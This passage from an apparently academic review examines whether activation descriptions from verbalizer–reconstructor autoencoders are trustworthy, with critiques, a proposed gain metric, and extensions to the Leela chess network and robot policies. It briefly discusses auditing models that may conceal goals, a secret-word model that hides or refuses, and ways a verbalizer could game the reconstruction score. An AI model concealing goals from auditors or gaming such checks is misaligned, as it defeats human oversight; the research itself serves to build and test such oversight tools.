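Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness is built into the test, because a description has to identify an activation to rebuild it but does not have to explain what the activation does. Their example is a description with two parts: the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

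The corridor descriptions about the lamp and the turn, which can earn identical scores, differ in the same way.

One possible reply is that the words about a state's role can matter, since changing one of them in the "penalized" experiment changed the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but not the conclusion. They think the new word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and the model's later behaviour, not the rebuilding score, showed what this activation did. They also reinterpret the finding that deleting true claims does more damage. False claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness and true claims are usually the closest.

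Their argument about the score is convincing, but it does not show that the descriptions are usually wrong. A verbalizer could learn to describe roles correctly because it started with the target's own weights, or because the role is sometimes the shortest way to identify the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then test these by other means, so they do not treat the score as proof either.

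Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are hardest to carry out where auditors most need the tool, for example when a model may be concealing a goal and nobody has a record of what it represents. They propose marking every claim about a state's role as unverified until it passes an experiment. An auditor would edit the claim, rebuild the vector from both the original and edited text, and check whether the score supports the claim at all. If the vectors differ, the auditor could add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

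### What a chess network would need

In the published method, the verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, so both can already use English and have layers that handle activations like those they have to describe. An autoencoder for Leela could not start this way, because a copy of Leela cannot read or write English. LLAMIA's bridge is a partial substitute, since it already projects Leela's activations into a language model, but the reconstructor would have to learn to map English back to Leela's vectors from scratch.

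The warm start is also a problem, since Leela's input is a board position, not text. The summaries worked because the target had processed text, so a description of that text was at least a first approximation to the contents of its activations. Researchers could use chess commentary for Leela instead, but the verbalizer would then start from what a person would say about the position, which may have little to do with how Leela represents it.

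The rebuilding test is also easier to cheat in chess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on texts longer than the descriptions, so the verbalizer could not copy a whole text into its description, but a chess position fits on one line. If the verbalizer listed the pieces and the reconstructor contained a copy of Leela's early layers, the reconstructor could run those layers on the position and recover the activation almost perfectly. The FVE would be close to 1, but a reader would learn only what was on the board.

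One safeguard would be to give the reconstructor the agent's current observation and count only the improvement from the description:

gain = FVE(observation and description) − FVE(observation alone)

In the corridor, the view of the junction alone gives an FVE of 0, and adding "The lamp was green" raises it to 0.96, a gain that comes entirely from the agent's memory. Giving the reconstructor the agent's current view would therefore suit agents that have to remember what they can no longer see. It works less well for Leela, whose activations depend entirely on its input. A powerful enough reconstructor could calculate them from the board, leaving nothing for the description to add, so the researchers would have to limit the reconstructor's ability to play chess.

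The descriptions are easier to check in games. Suppose an autoencoder's description of Leela's state included "a rook protects h7". A researcher could delete this claim, convert the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and add the difference to Leela's activation. If the claim correctly describes the state's role, Leela should give a higher probability to a capture on h7. Lin and colleagues have already shown that editing this kind of information changes Leela's preference for a checkmate on that square. A chess program could repeat the test on thousands of positions in which only the relevant rook differs, which is much harder to arrange for a concealed motive in a language model.

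### Robot policies that began as language models

Some robot policies are an intermediate case. A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that can also process images, and developers then train it to output movements. Unlike Leela, it inherits a vocabulary, which also allows simpler ways of interpreting it.

One of these is the logit lens. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its final activation by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words. The same calculation works on the vector that a single hidden unit adds to the activation. If the top words for one unit in a robot policy were "up", "rise" and "lift", the unit might help to raise the arm.

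Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from that of a copy with a secret word, then applied the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when the copy was giving hints, but in some conditions it ranked hardly better than with shuffled labels, especially when the copy refused to answer or talked about something else. Subtracting a language model's activations from those of a robot policy built on it, using the same images and instructions for both, could isolate what robot training adds.

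An autoencoder for the original language model might also work on the robot policy, depending on how much the robot training had changed the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested such transfer between language models. After a small Qwen model was lightly trained on a word game, the descriptions of its activations gave a slightly higher FVE than before. For the much larger Llama model, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the game. For a version of Qwen that had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code, the old autoencoder was no longer usable. Learning to control a robot could change a model at least as much as learning to write code. A low FVE on the policy's own activations would show early that the old descriptions no longer fit.

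A vocabulary inherited from a language model can also mislead. During robot training, a unit that once made the word "up" more likely may take on a different function, such as slowing the arm near an obstacle. If the word matrix stays the same, the logit lens could still return "up". Researchers can test whether the word still fits by strengthening the unit while the robot works. If the arm slows and does not rise, "up" describes only what the unit did in the language model.
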